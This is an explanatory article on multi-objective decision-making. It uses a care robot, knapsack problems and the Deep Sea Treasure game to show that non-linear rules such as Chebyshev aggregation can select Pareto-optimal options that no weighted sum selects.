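# Can non-linear aggregation of several objectives select actions that no weighted sum selects?

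## Objectives, weighted sums and the claim to be tested

Multi-objective decision-making is a field of decision theory and computer science that studies choices in which several objectives conflict. A reservoir operator, for example, wants hydroelectric power, enough water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding. To choose, a person or program has to combine each option's scores on these objectives into a single ranking of the options. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), most research on automated decision-making either assumes a single objective or considers a weighted sum adequate.

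Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley, Cameron Foale, Sally Firmin and Jane Mummery disputed this in their 2018 paper, *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They argued that when an artificial agent has to do a job while respecting human interests, there are some courses of action that no weighted sum will lead it to choose. Testing that argument requires a few definitions.

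### Three ways across a city

A traveller crossing a city cares about speed and saving money. These are two *objectives*, which are numerically scored quantities that the decision-maker should make large. (Cost, which the traveller wants small, becomes an objective when its sign is changed.) In this made-up example, a taxi scores 10 for speed and 0 for saving money, a bus scores 0 and 10, and a tram scores 4 and 4. An option's *value vector* lists its scores, one for each objective, so the taxi's is (10, 0).

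An agent that acts many times in a row needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy is deterministic if it never randomises. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a multi-objective agent receives a list of rewards at every step. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds up these lists over a whole run, giving later rewards somewhat less weight, and defines the policy's value vector as the average of that total.

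The *attainable set* contains every value vector the agent can achieve with its available options. For the traveller, it has three members: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). It would have more if the traveller could choose at random and cared only about average scores.

An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The taxi, the bus and the tram all qualify. A slower tram with scores of (3, 4) would not, because the first tram matches it on thrift and beats it on speed. The value vectors of all the Pareto-optimal options make up the *Pareto front*. This comparison rules out the slower tram but doesn't choose among the other three options. To choose, the traveller needs an *aggregation function*, a rule that turns a value vector into one number or one ranking. Much of the literature calls it a scalarisation function or, when it represents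 someone's preferences, a utility function.

The weighted sum is the linear aggregation function. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so we can give speed the weight w and thrift the weight 1 − w. The taxi's total is then 10w, the bus's is 10(1 − w), and the tram's is 4 for every w. The taxi's and bus's totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, and the tram never comes first.

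| Option | Speed | Thrift | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Tram | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A Pareto-optimal option is *supported* if some weighted sum ranks it first, ties included. The tram is *unsupported*. On a graph of speed against thrift, it lies below the straight line from the taxi to the bus, where the front curves inwards. A better tram, at (6, 6), would lie above that line, and equal weights would select it. Yet a traveller who hates both slow travel and overspending could reasonably take the tram at (4, 4). Judging each option by its worse score, as in the last column of the table, is a non-linear rule that also selects the tram.

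### Expected utility, and a special case of it

The traveller knew what each option would bring. When results are uncertain, the standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. It gives each possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and ranks an act A by the average of these numbers, each counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o)

Here P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent should choose an act with the highest EU.

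*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a walk with a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it behind has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities 0, 5 and 10 are replaced with 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utilities therefore carry more information than an order of preference. Multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which action has the highest expected utility, but a non-linear change of scale can.

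The agents that Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale, Firmin and Mummery had in mind use a particular kind of utility function:

U = w0·UP + Σ wi·UAi

UP is the primary utility, which scores how well the agent does its job. Each UAi is an alignment utility, which scores how well the agent respects one of the other things people care about, such as safety or the law. The w's are fixed weights. An agent of this type picks the action with the highest expected weighted sum.

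Expected utility theory does not require this form. It shows that preferences between gambles that meet certain conditions correspond to some utility function over outcomes, but that function may combine the features of an outcome in any way. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example with two features, health and wealth. An agent assigns utility 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A gamble in which all four combinations are equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while a gamble with even odds of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5. The chance of health is one half in each gamble, and so is the chance of wealth, so an agent whose utility was a health term plus a wealth term would be indifferent between them. This agent prefers the second gamble, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

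Bacchus and Grove also state that utility is a sum of separate terms if and only if the agent cares only about the probability of each feature separately, not about how the features occur together. This is a strong condition, and imposing it requires a further argument, such as John Harsanyi's theorem about combining the utilities of several people.

The weighted form restricts an agent only if someone has fixed its components beforehand. A designer who is free to define UP can make it any utility function, set w0 to 1 and every other weight to 0, and call the result a weighted sum. Mertens and colleagues describe a less trivial version. If the agent's features record which state it is in, every reward function that depends on the state becomes a weighted sum of those features. They add that this works for rewards that the agent can judge step by step, but does not in general reproduce a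 non-linear judgement of totals that build up over time. So the claim that "no weighted sum selects this option" is always relative to a given list of objectives. For example, the traveller's tram is unsupported with respect to speed and thrift, but a weighted sum selects it if we add "avoids extremes" as a third objective with a large enough weight.

### Averages or single outcomes

Uncertainty raises another issue, which does not arise for an agent that adds up a single reward. Let v be the value vector of one outcome, E[...] the average over all possible outcomes, and f the aggregation function. The agent can average first and then apply f, or apply f first and then average.

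*Aggregating averages* means averaging the scores on each objective first and then applying f to the averages: f(E[v]). The reinforcement learning literature calls this scalarised expected return, or SER. *Aggregating outcomes* means applying f to each possible outcome and then averaging the results: E[f(v)], which the same literature calls expected scalarised return, or ESR. With a weighted sum the order makes no difference, and with other functions it may:

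- If f(v) = w1·v1 + w2·v2, then E[f(v)] = w1·E[v1] + w2·E[v2] = f(E[v]).
- If f(v) = v1·v2, and v is (3, 0) or (0, 3) at even odds, then f(E[v]) = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but E[f(v)] = 0.

The numbers in the second line come from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), which compares the gamble with a sure (1, 1). The sure option scores 1 whether the agent averages or multiplies first. An agent that multiplies the two objectives' averages therefore takes the gamble, while an agent that multiplies the objectives within each outcome and then averages the products refuses it.

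Whether to average or aggregate first depends on whether the decision-maker is affected by average results or by each single outcome. Hayes and colleagues imagine a commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times. Early days make up for late ones, so the commuter can average each objective over many journeys before aggregating. If a strict employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well by itself, so the commuter should aggregate the objectives for each journey before averaging. The same applies to a patient who will have a treatment only once. Economists have encountered the problem independently. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, call the two procedures "first-expectation-then-aggregation" and "first-aggregation-then-expectation". They regard both as useful and report no consensus on how to evaluate risky options with several dimensions.

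The order of aggregating and averaging also determines how far a non-linear rule departs from expected utility theory. An agent that applies f to each outcome and then averages is an expected utility maximiser with utility function f, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes in passing. An agent that averages each objective first and then applies a non-linear f need not be one. In the product example, the gamble is worth 2.25 under this second method, whereas averaging the values of its two possible results, both 0, gives 0.

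Some non-linear rules also trade off the objectives exactly as a weighted sum does. Suppose an agent computes a positive weighted sum and then squares it. If it aggregates averages, squaring doesn't change its choice, because the option with the largest sum also has the largest square. If it aggregates outcomes, squaring can change its choice, as the new utilities did for the walker with the umbrella, but only by changing the agent's attitude to risk. The trade-off between the objectives stays the same.

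### The claim, and what would make it true

Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale, Firmin and Mummery argue that an artificial agent must weigh several factors that may conflict, whether the framework for controlling its behaviour is based on ethics, law or safety engineering. If the agent maximises the expected value of w0·UP + Σ wi·UAi, they argue, it can select only options that are best for some set of weights. Good compromises between the job and the other factors may not be among these options, in which case no adjustment of the weights will make the agent select them. Vamplew et al. therefore propose keeping the utilities separate as a vector and letting the agent choose its action by a non-linear rule.

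David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to account for intelligence, and noted that one reward signal can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept the second point in *Scalar reward is not enough*, but argue that the weighting limits what the agent can find. No weights favour a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front, such as the tram.

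Designers are slow to give up weighted sums because they have a practical advantage. Roijers and colleagues show that the weights can be applied to each reward as it arrives, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward. Standard methods can then solve it, and some deterministic policy that looks only at the current situation is optimal. A non-linear rule generally loses this advantage, because applying it to the total reward no longer gives the same result as applying it to each reward and adding up the results. It is therefore worth using only if the options that weighted sums miss justify the added difficulty.

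Testing the claim involves three questions. The first is whether there is an option that no weights select. This depends on the geometry of the attainable set, so the answer can change even when the objectives stay the same. For example, such an option exists when the tram is at (4, 4) but not when it is at (6, 6).

Even if there is an option that no weighted sum selects, a non-linear rule may not select it either. A traveller who squares each score and adds the squares gives the taxi 100, the bus 100 and the tram 32, which puts the tram, the compromise option, further behind than equal weights do. Judging each option by its worse score is also non-linear, and it selects the tram. Anyone arguing for non-linear aggregation therefore has to specify which function they mean.

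Whether an unsupported option is worth selecting depends on what the decision-maker values. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner with three policies: dig where there is only one mineral, dig where there is only another, or dig at a site that has both but less in total. The mixed site may be unsupported. An owner with two clients who have different interests may well still want it because it gives each of them something, and a weighted sum would misrepresent that preference. But if the owner sells everything on the open market at a fixed price per kilo, the weighted sum is the revenue, with the prices as weights, and passing over the mixed site is the right decision.

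## A care robot with five actions

Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale, Firmin and Mummery illustrated their 2018 argument with a robot that looks after a patient. Its two objectives are to get the patient to comply with a treatment and to respect the patient's autonomy, which means leaving decisions to the patient. A weighted sum can select only two of the robot's five possible actions, whatever the weights.

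The paper only plots the actions on a graph, so the scores and descriptions below are illustrative. Compliance is the share of prescribed doses that the patient takes, and autonomy is a rating from 0 to 1.

| Action | What the robot does | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Stands over the patient until each dose is gone | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| a3 | Insists on each dose but lets the patient pick the hour | 0.9 | 0.1 |
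| a4 | Argues for each dose but accepts a firm refusal | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| a5 | Reminds the patient twice | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| a2 | Puts the pills within reach and says nothing more | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Compliance falls and autonomy rises from each row to the next, so all five actions are Pareto-optimal. A hospital could reasonably prefer a4, because the patient takes four doses out of five and can still refuse. The patient has no say under a1 and misses half the doses under a2.

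Let w be the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy. The total for a1 is w, and the total for a2 is 0.5w + (1 − w), or 1 − 0.5w. These are equal when w = 2/3. The robot chooses a2 below that weight and a1 above it.

| Action | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2/3 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| a3 | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.740 |
| a4 | 0.550 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
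| a5 | 0.600 | 0.617 | 0.630 |
| a2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.600 |

a4 comes closest to the highest weighted sum at w = 2/3, where it still trails by 0.033. An engineer who wants somewhat more compliance than a2 delivers therefore can't get it by adjusting the weights. As w rises from zero, the robot leaves the pills on the table until w reaches 2/3, then switches to standing over the patient.

### Why no weights select the middle actions

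On a graph of compliance against autonomy, the straight line from a1 to a2 passes above the other three actions. At a compliance of 0.8, for example, the line is at an autonomy of 0.4, while a4 has only 0.3. An option strictly below the line joining two others loses to one of them under every weighting. For a4, the proof goes like this:

1. Some point on the line beats a4 on both objectives. Two-thirds of a1's scores plus one-third of a2's gives such a point, at about (0.83, 0.33).
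2. Because that point is higher on both objectives, every weighted sum gives it a higher total than a4. (The weights can't be negative, and at least one must be positive.)
3. The point's total is two-thirds of a1's total plus one-third of a2's. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so either a1 or a2 has a total at least as high as the point's, and therefore higher than a4's.

If w·v stands for the weighted sum of the scores in v, the whole argument fits on one line:

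w·a4 < w·(⅔a1 + ⅓a2) = ⅔(w·a1) + ⅓(w·a2) ≤ the larger of w·a1 and w·a2

The equality in the middle holds because the sum is linear. It can fail for a non-linear rule, and then the argument no longer works. None of the five actions has the scores (0.83, 0.33), although a robot that could choose randomly between a1 and a2 would achieve them on average.

This failure was already well known among optimisation researchers in 1997, when Indraneel Das and John Dennis published a geometrical explanation of it. They also examined the tendency of evenly spaced weights to produce unevenly spaced options, even where the front curves outwards.

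With three or more objectives, checking lines between pairs of options is not enough. Suppose three options score (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a compromise scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). No line between two of the others passes above the compromise, because any blend of two scores 0 on one objective, where the compromise scores 0.3. But the average of all three is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which beats the compromise on every objective, so the compromise is unsupported.

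A linear program settles the matter for any number of objectives. This is a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. To test option x against competitors y1, y2 and so on, look for weights w and a number g that

- maximise g,
- subject to w·x − w·yj ≥ g for every competitor yj,
- with no weight negative and all the weights adding up to 1.

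The number g is x's margin over its strongest competitor. If the best achievable g is zero or more, x is supported, and the weights the program found prove it. If it is negative, x is unsupported. For a4 the best g is −1/30, at w = 2/3, which is the gap of 0.033 in the table. By linear programming duality, the best g is negative exactly when some blend of the competitors beats x on every objective. The argument about the line therefore covers every case if we replace the line with blends of any number of options.

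Whether an option counts as "supported" can depend on whether weights are allowed to be zero. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, found that researchers had been using several definitions of the term, which can disagree when there are more than two objectives. In their example, four options have costs of (2, 9, 1), (3, 6, 1), (8, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1), and lower is better. The last option ties for first place if all the weight goes on the third cost, which is the same for all four. It loses once the other two costs have any positive weight, because a blend of the second and third options costs (6, 4.2, 1). Könen and Stiglmayr call such an option "weakly supported". A designer who wants every objective to count should treat it as an option that no weighted sum selects. The care robot's three middle actions are unsupported whether or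 not zero weights are allowed.

### Rules that do select them

Perhaps the hospital prefers a4 because the patient must keep some minimum of autonomy, and above this minimum the treatment matters most. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering* expresses this directly by satisfying one objective up to a set level and then maximising the next. With a threshold of 0.3 on autonomy, a1 and a3 fail. Of the remaining actions, a4 has the highest compliance, so the robot chooses it.

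Each of the five actions comes first at some threshold, and the same is true of any Pareto-optimal option in a problem with two objectives. When the threshold equals the option's own score on the first objective, no rival can meet it and score higher on the second, because then the option would not be Pareto-optimal.

The drawback is an abrupt cutoff at an autonomy of 0.3. An action with perfect compliance and an autonomy of 0.29 would lose to a4, even though it has only 0.01 less autonomy and the patient would take another fifth of the doses. That may be correct if 0.3 is a legal minimum, but it is hard to defend if 0.3 is a rough guess.

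*Chebyshev aggregation* (also spelled Tchebycheff) has no such edge. It measures how far each option falls short, on each objective, of an ideal point slightly better than anything the agent can attain on that objective. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and ranks options by their largest weighted shortfall, smallest first. The robot example uses an ideal point of (1.1, 1.1) and weights of 1/0.3 on compliance and 1/0.8 on autonomy.

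| Action | Weighted shortfall in compliance | Weighted shortfall in autonomy | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.33 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| a3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| a4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a5 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| a2 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

The action a4 has the smallest entry in the last column, so it comes first. The method used to choose the weights can put any Pareto-optimal option x first, whatever the shape of the front. Let z be the ideal point, and give each objective i the weight 1/(zi − xi), which is one divided by x's shortfall on that objective. All of x's weighted shortfalls then equal 1. Another option y could tie with x or rank above it only if none of y's weighted shortfalls exceeded 1, which would make y at least as good as x on every objective. Since x is Pareto-optimal, that is possible only if the two have identical scores. So x comes first, and no option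 with different scores ties with it.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the corresponding results for reinforcement learning policies. If an agent must use deterministic policies, weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal ones, while Chebyshev aggregation can reach them all. Their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a way to learn the policy, and they leave efficient algorithms for the deterministic case as an open question.

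The next table compares the three families of rules. For the weighted sum and Chebyshev aggregation, it shows the ratio of the compliance weight to the autonomy weight at which each action comes first.

| Action | Weighted sum: weight ratio | Chebyshev: weight ratio | Threshold on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | below 2 | below 0.92 | above 0.55, up to 1 |
| a5 | never | 0.92 to 1.78 | above 0.3, up to 0.55 |
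| a4 | never | 1.78 to 3.33 | above 0.1, up to 0.3 |
| a3 | never | 3.33 to 5.5 | above 0, up to 0.1 |
| a1 | above 2 | above 5.5 | 0 |

With Chebyshev aggregation, an engineer who gradually raises the weight on compliance moves through the actions one at a time, from the most permissive to the most coercive. The range of weights that selects each action is fairly wide, so the engineer doesn't need an exact value to get a4.

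Chebyshev aggregation also has a defect, because it can give first place to an option that is not Pareto-optimal. An option is *weakly Pareto-optimal* if no other option beats it on every objective, so another option can still match it on one objective and beat it on the rest. An example from Qiu and colleagues includes one option with scores of (0.8, 0.7) and another with (0.8, 0.2). Anyone who cares about both objectives should choose the first. But if the ideal point is (0.9, 0.8) and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the two options tie. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.09 for both, since it comes from the first objective, where their scores are equal.

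The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls. With a multiplier of 0.01, the better option's total is 0.092 and the worse option's is 0.097, which breaks the tie correctly. Lust and Teghem (2010), in *The multiobjective multidimensional knapsack problem*, mention a search method that uses an "augmented" Chebyshev function of this kind. The multiplier has to stay small because a large one makes the rule close to a plain sum. With the weights chosen above for the robot, a4 stays first for any multiplier below 2.5, and a2 overtakes it beyond that.

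Weighted sums avoid this problem when every weight is positive, because they then select only Pareto-optimal actions. They can't select all of those actions, whereas Chebyshev aggregation can, but it needs a tie-break to exclude actions that aren't Pareto-optimal.

All of these results concern families of rules with adjustable settings. A single fixed rule selects only the option it ranks first, which need not be the compromise, as with the traveller's sum of squares. Ranking the robot's actions by the lower of their two scores puts a5 first, with 0.55. Multiplying the two scores puts a2 first, with 0.5, but a weighted sum with equal weights also selects a2.

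Choosing the weights 1/0.3 and 1/0.8 is also somewhat circular, since they come from a4's own scores. They show that Chebyshev aggregation can select a4, but someone who didn't already want a4 would have no reason to pick them. The threshold is better in this respect because a hospital can decide, before it knows what actions the robot has, that patients must keep an autonomy of at least 0.3.

### What the limit applies to

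Like the traveller's tram, a4 is unsupported only relative to the given objectives. A utility function defined directly on the actions that assigns 1 to a4 and 0 to the rest would select it.

Whether a4 is unsupported also depends on the scale of each score. If the hospital replaces each autonomy rating with its square root, 0.1 becomes 0.32, 0.3 becomes 0.55 and 0.55 becomes 0.74. The actions keep their order on autonomy, but the weighted sum at w = 2/3 now selects a4, which no weights could select on the original scale. Its weighted sum is 0.716, compared with 0.705 for a3, 0.681 for a5 and 0.667 for a1 and a2.

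How much this matters depends on whether the scores measure amounts or only rank the actions. Compliance has a natural unit, since twice the score is twice as many doses. It is much less clear that the step in autonomy from 0.1 to 0.3 is the same size as the step from 0.3 to 0.5. If the ratings give only an order, they don't determine whether a4 lies above or below the line, so calling it unsupported means little. The 2018 claim is most convincing when every objective has a defensible unit, such as money, time or doses.

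A defender of non-linear aggregation can fairly answer that the square root is non-linear. The new sum, w·(compliance) + (1 − w)·√(autonomy), is not a weighted sum of the original ratings, so the hospital would have adopted a non-linear rule by changing the scale.

The same exchange comes up in a more general form. A sceptic can say that non-linear aggregation is just single-objective maximisation with a more complicated objective: compute the value vector v, apply the function f, and the agent is maximising one number, f(v). For a single choice among options with known scores, the sceptic is right. Chebyshev aggregation maximises the negative of the largest weighted shortfall. Even thresholded lexicographic ordering, which compares options without producing a number, ranks the robot's five actions, and anyone can turn a ranking of five actions into a utility function by numbering them from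 the bottom up. (Whether a reward paid out step by step can express every ranking of *policies* is a harder question.)

So it is wrong to say that single-objective agents cannot find these compromises in choices of this kind. But a weighted sum of compliance and autonomy still cannot select a4. The more complicated objective selects a4 because it is not such a sum, so a designer who accepts the sceptic's description still has to decide what shape f should have.

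Keeping the scores separate until the robot chooses an action has other advantages. People can inspect the vector of scores to see why the robot acted as it did, and they can change the aggregation function later without retraining the robot from scratch. But an agent that uses a weighted sum can have both advantages too, so they don't show that the rule for combining the scores should be non-linear.

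### How common unsupported options are

The robot's scores are illustrative, so they don't show whether real problems look like this. Better evidence comes from combinatorial optimisation, which studies choices among combinations of indivisible things, such as routes through a network or assignments of workers to jobs. In a knapsack problem, someone packs items of different weights into a bag with limited capacity. In the two-objective version, each item has two values, and the packer wants a high total of each.

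*Core problems in bi-criteria {0, 1}-knapsack problems* (Gomes da Silva, Clímaco and Figueira, 2008) works through a case with seven items, in which four of the seven Pareto-optimal ways to pack the bag are unsupported. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows which weights on the first value, if any, select each packing.

| Items packed | First value | Second value | Weight on the first value |
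|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 97 | 298 | below 0.61 |
| 3, 5, 6, 7 | 105 | 262 | none |
| 1, 4, 6 | 125 | 243 | none |
| 1, 6, 7 | 129 | 238 | none |
| 1, 4, 7 | 139 | 233 | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| 1, 5, 7 | 142 | 199 | none |
| 1, 3, 7 | 147 | 197 | above 0.82 |

The gaps arise because the packer can't take half an item. In a linear problem where every quantity is divisible, all Pareto-optimal solutions are supported, a result that Könen and Stiglmayr credit to Isermann (1974). They report that unsupported solutions typically outnumber supported ones when items are indivisible, and that researchers shouldn't neglect them because they "may be reasonable compromise solutions".

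Researchers have long worked around this problem. Lust and Teghem describe a two-phase method for problems with two objectives. The first phase uses weighted sums to find the supported solutions. The second searches the triangle between each pair of neighbouring supported solutions, where any unsupported ones must lie. The second phase is harder, and its details depend on the type of problem. By 1998, an improved version of the method could solve randomly generated knapsack problems with up to 500 items.

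Counting missed solutions can exaggerate the loss, though, because a missed solution may have a supported neighbour that is nearly as good. Sayın (2024) examined knapsack and assignment problems in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*. The unsupported solutions outnumbered the supported ones, but the supported ones almost always represented the whole front well.

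Könen and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, report a similar result for networks that carry goods or traffic. Some supported solutions sit at the corners of the front's outer boundary, and others lie on the straight edges or flat faces between corners. In networks whose links have high capacities, however, the corners alone represented the front poorly, and good coverage required the full set of supported solutions. An agent that chooses by weighted sum may miss the solutions between corners, because each can at best tie with the corners around it and is picked only if the tie-break happens to favour it.

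One measure in the network study is the hypervolume ratio. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area of the region of points that some option matches or beats, measured from a reference point. The ratio divides the area for the supported options by the area for the whole front. Measured from (0, 0), the three supported ways to pack the seven-item bag cover 99% of the full area, even though weighted sums miss four of the seven solutions. For the care robot, the two supported actions cover only 78%.

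The robot example is therefore less favourable to weighted sums than the optimisation benchmarks are, because its only supported actions are the two extremes. A robot with hundreds of finely graded ways to persuade a patient might well have supported actions close to whatever the hospital wanted. But the benchmarks mostly use randomly generated numbers, and nobody has shown that care robots' options are distributed in the same way.

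Good coverage of the front also doesn't guarantee a good result for a particular decision-maker. If the packer needs a second value of at least 240 and wants the highest first value possible within that limit, the best supported selection has a first value of 97, while the unsupported selection of items 1, 4 and 6 has 125. If a hospital requires an autonomy of at least 0.3, the best supported action is a2, and the patient misses half the doses instead of a fifth.

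## A submarine searching for treasure: does a learning agent find the missing policies?

The care robot chose once, from a short list of actions with known scores. A learning agent has to discover by trial and error what its policies yield, so it can miss the policy that its aggregation function ranks first. Researchers often study this with Deep Sea Treasure, a small computer game that Peter Vamplew and three co-authors introduced in a 2008 paper on the limits of weighted sums.

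The agent steers a submarine through an 11 by 10 grid, starting in the top left corner and moving one cell at a time. Each column holds one treasure, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. According to *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022), each step earns a reward of −1 on the time objective, while reaching a treasure earns its value on the treasure objective and ends the game. Nothing is random, and taking the shortest route to any of the treasures is a Pareto-optimal policy.

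The last three columns of the table give each treasure's weighted sum when treasure has weight w and time has weight 1 − w.

| Treasure | Steps | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.128 | Total at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.74 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.5 | −2.36 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 5 | −4.2 | −3.98 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 7 | −5.8 | −5.47 | −4.6 |
| 8 | 8 | −6.4 | −5.96 | −4.8 |
| 16 | 9 | −6.5 | −5.81 | −4.0 |
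| 24 | 13 | −9.3 | −8.28 | −5.6 |
| 50 | 14 | −7.6 | −5.83 | −1.2 |
| 74 | 17 | −7.9 | −5.38 | 1.2 |
| 124 | 19 | −4.7 | −0.74 | 9.6 |

A weighted sum selects either the nearest treasure or the farthest. The nearest scores w − (1 − w), and the farthest scores 124w − 19(1 − w). The scores are equal when 141w = 18, so the choice switches at w ≈ 0.128. The farthest treasure takes 18 more steps to reach than the nearest and is worth 123 more, or about 6.8 per extra step. An agent therefore chooses the farthest treasure if it counts each step as a loss of less than about 6.8 units of treasure, and the nearest if it counts the loss as greater.

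The other eight treasures lie below the straight line between these two, most of them by a wide margin. A treasure of 50 on that line would take about 8 steps to reach, but the real one takes 14. A submarine with enough air for 15 steps should still choose it, because the nearest treasure is almost worthless and the farthest is out of range. A threshold on treasure or a suitable Chebyshev weighting ranks the 50 treasure first.

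### Why a non-linear score is harder to learn

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This update comes from the Bellman equation, which breaks the value of a long course of action into one reward plus the value of the rest. With it, an agent can learn a 19-step route one step at a time.

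The equation requires the scores of separate rewards to add up to the score of the total reward. This holds for weighted sums but not for Chebyshev scores, as Roijers and colleagues show with an agent that receives rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and the small tie-breaking multiplier is 0.01. The total reward, (3, 3), has no shortfall and scores 0. Each separate reward falls short by 3 on one objective and scores −1.515, so the two scores add up to −3.03.

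A second route shows how much damage this can do:

| Route | Rewards | Score of the total | Sum of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3), then (3, 0) | 0 | −3.03 |
| B | (1, 1), then (1, 1) | −0.51 | −2.04 |

Route A ends with 3 on each objective and route B with 2. An agent that scores each reward as it arrives still learns to take route B, which is worse on both objectives.

In 2013, Kristof Van Moffaert, Madalina Drugan and Ann Nowé published a Q-learner that avoids this mistake. It keeps a separate estimate for each objective, so it adds up ordinary rewards, and it applies the aggregation function only when it compares actions. But the estimates cover only future rewards. Once the submarine is under way, the comparison omits the steps already taken, and this can change which treasure ranks first.

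Suppose the agent should fetch the treasure worth 50, and the ideal point is (128, 3), which is 4 better than the best attainable score on each objective. The method described for the care robot then gives weights of 0.179 for treasure and 0.821 for time. The table shows the largest weighted shortfall for three treasures. The agent chooses the treasure for which this value is smallest.

| Treasure | At the start | After four moves to the right |
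|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.96 | 13.96 |
| 74 | 16.42 | 13.14 |
| 124 | 18.06 | 14.78 |

At the start, the rule ranks the treasure worth 50 first, as intended. Four moves later, the 74 is only 13 steps away instead of 17, and the rule ranks it first. After eleven moves, when the submarine is heading down towards the 74, the rule ranks the 124 first. The agent therefore ends up at the farthest treasure, which it would also have reached using a weighted sum with the same weights.

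This calculation assumes that the agent has the distance to every treasure, but a Q-learner of this kind stores only one estimate per objective for each action. It calculates each estimate as if it will follow its own rule afterwards. If that rule eventually leads to the 124, the entry for "move right" holds the scores for the 124, and the table no longer contains those for the 50.

Adding the rewards collected so far to the estimates would solve the problem, and doing so matters even more when outcomes are random. But the agent then has to treat the same position as a different situation for each possible history of rewards. Roijers and colleagues warn that this can create so many situations that the learning task becomes intractable.

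### Three learners on the same game

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested their learner on Deep Sea Treasure and showed that, with Chebyshev aggregation, it could find treasures that weighted sums miss. It didn't find them all, and Dornheim reports that it reached a hypervolume of 938, compared with 1,155 for the full set of ten. The nearest and farthest treasures alone give 762, so the Chebyshev learner covered about 45% of the difference between 762 and 1,155.

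A year later, Van Moffaert and Nowé published Pareto Q-learning, which postpones aggregation until training is over. For each action, the table holds a set of value vectors, one for each way of continuing, and the agent deletes any vector that another beats. Reward vectors still add up, so the agent can update the whole set much as ordinary Q-learning updates one number. After training, the entries for the starting position list the available trade-offs, and the user can apply any linear or non-linear aggregation function to them.

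In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared Pareto Q-learning with two versions of the 2013 learner, one using weighted sums and the other Chebyshev aggregation. Pareto Q-learning needs no weights. For each version of the 2013 learner, they trained a separate agent for 400,000 steps at each of eleven weight settings, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, then pooled the eleven agents' solutions. They repeated the whole experiment with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

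| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Distance from the true front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Steps until results levelled off | about 150,000 | about 150,000 | about 60,000 | |

Chebyshev aggregation can rank any Pareto-optimal policy first, but here it found only one more solution than the weighted sum. It also took about 1.65 million training steps, compared with 60,000 for Pareto Q-learning, because each weight setting needs its own run of 150,000 steps.

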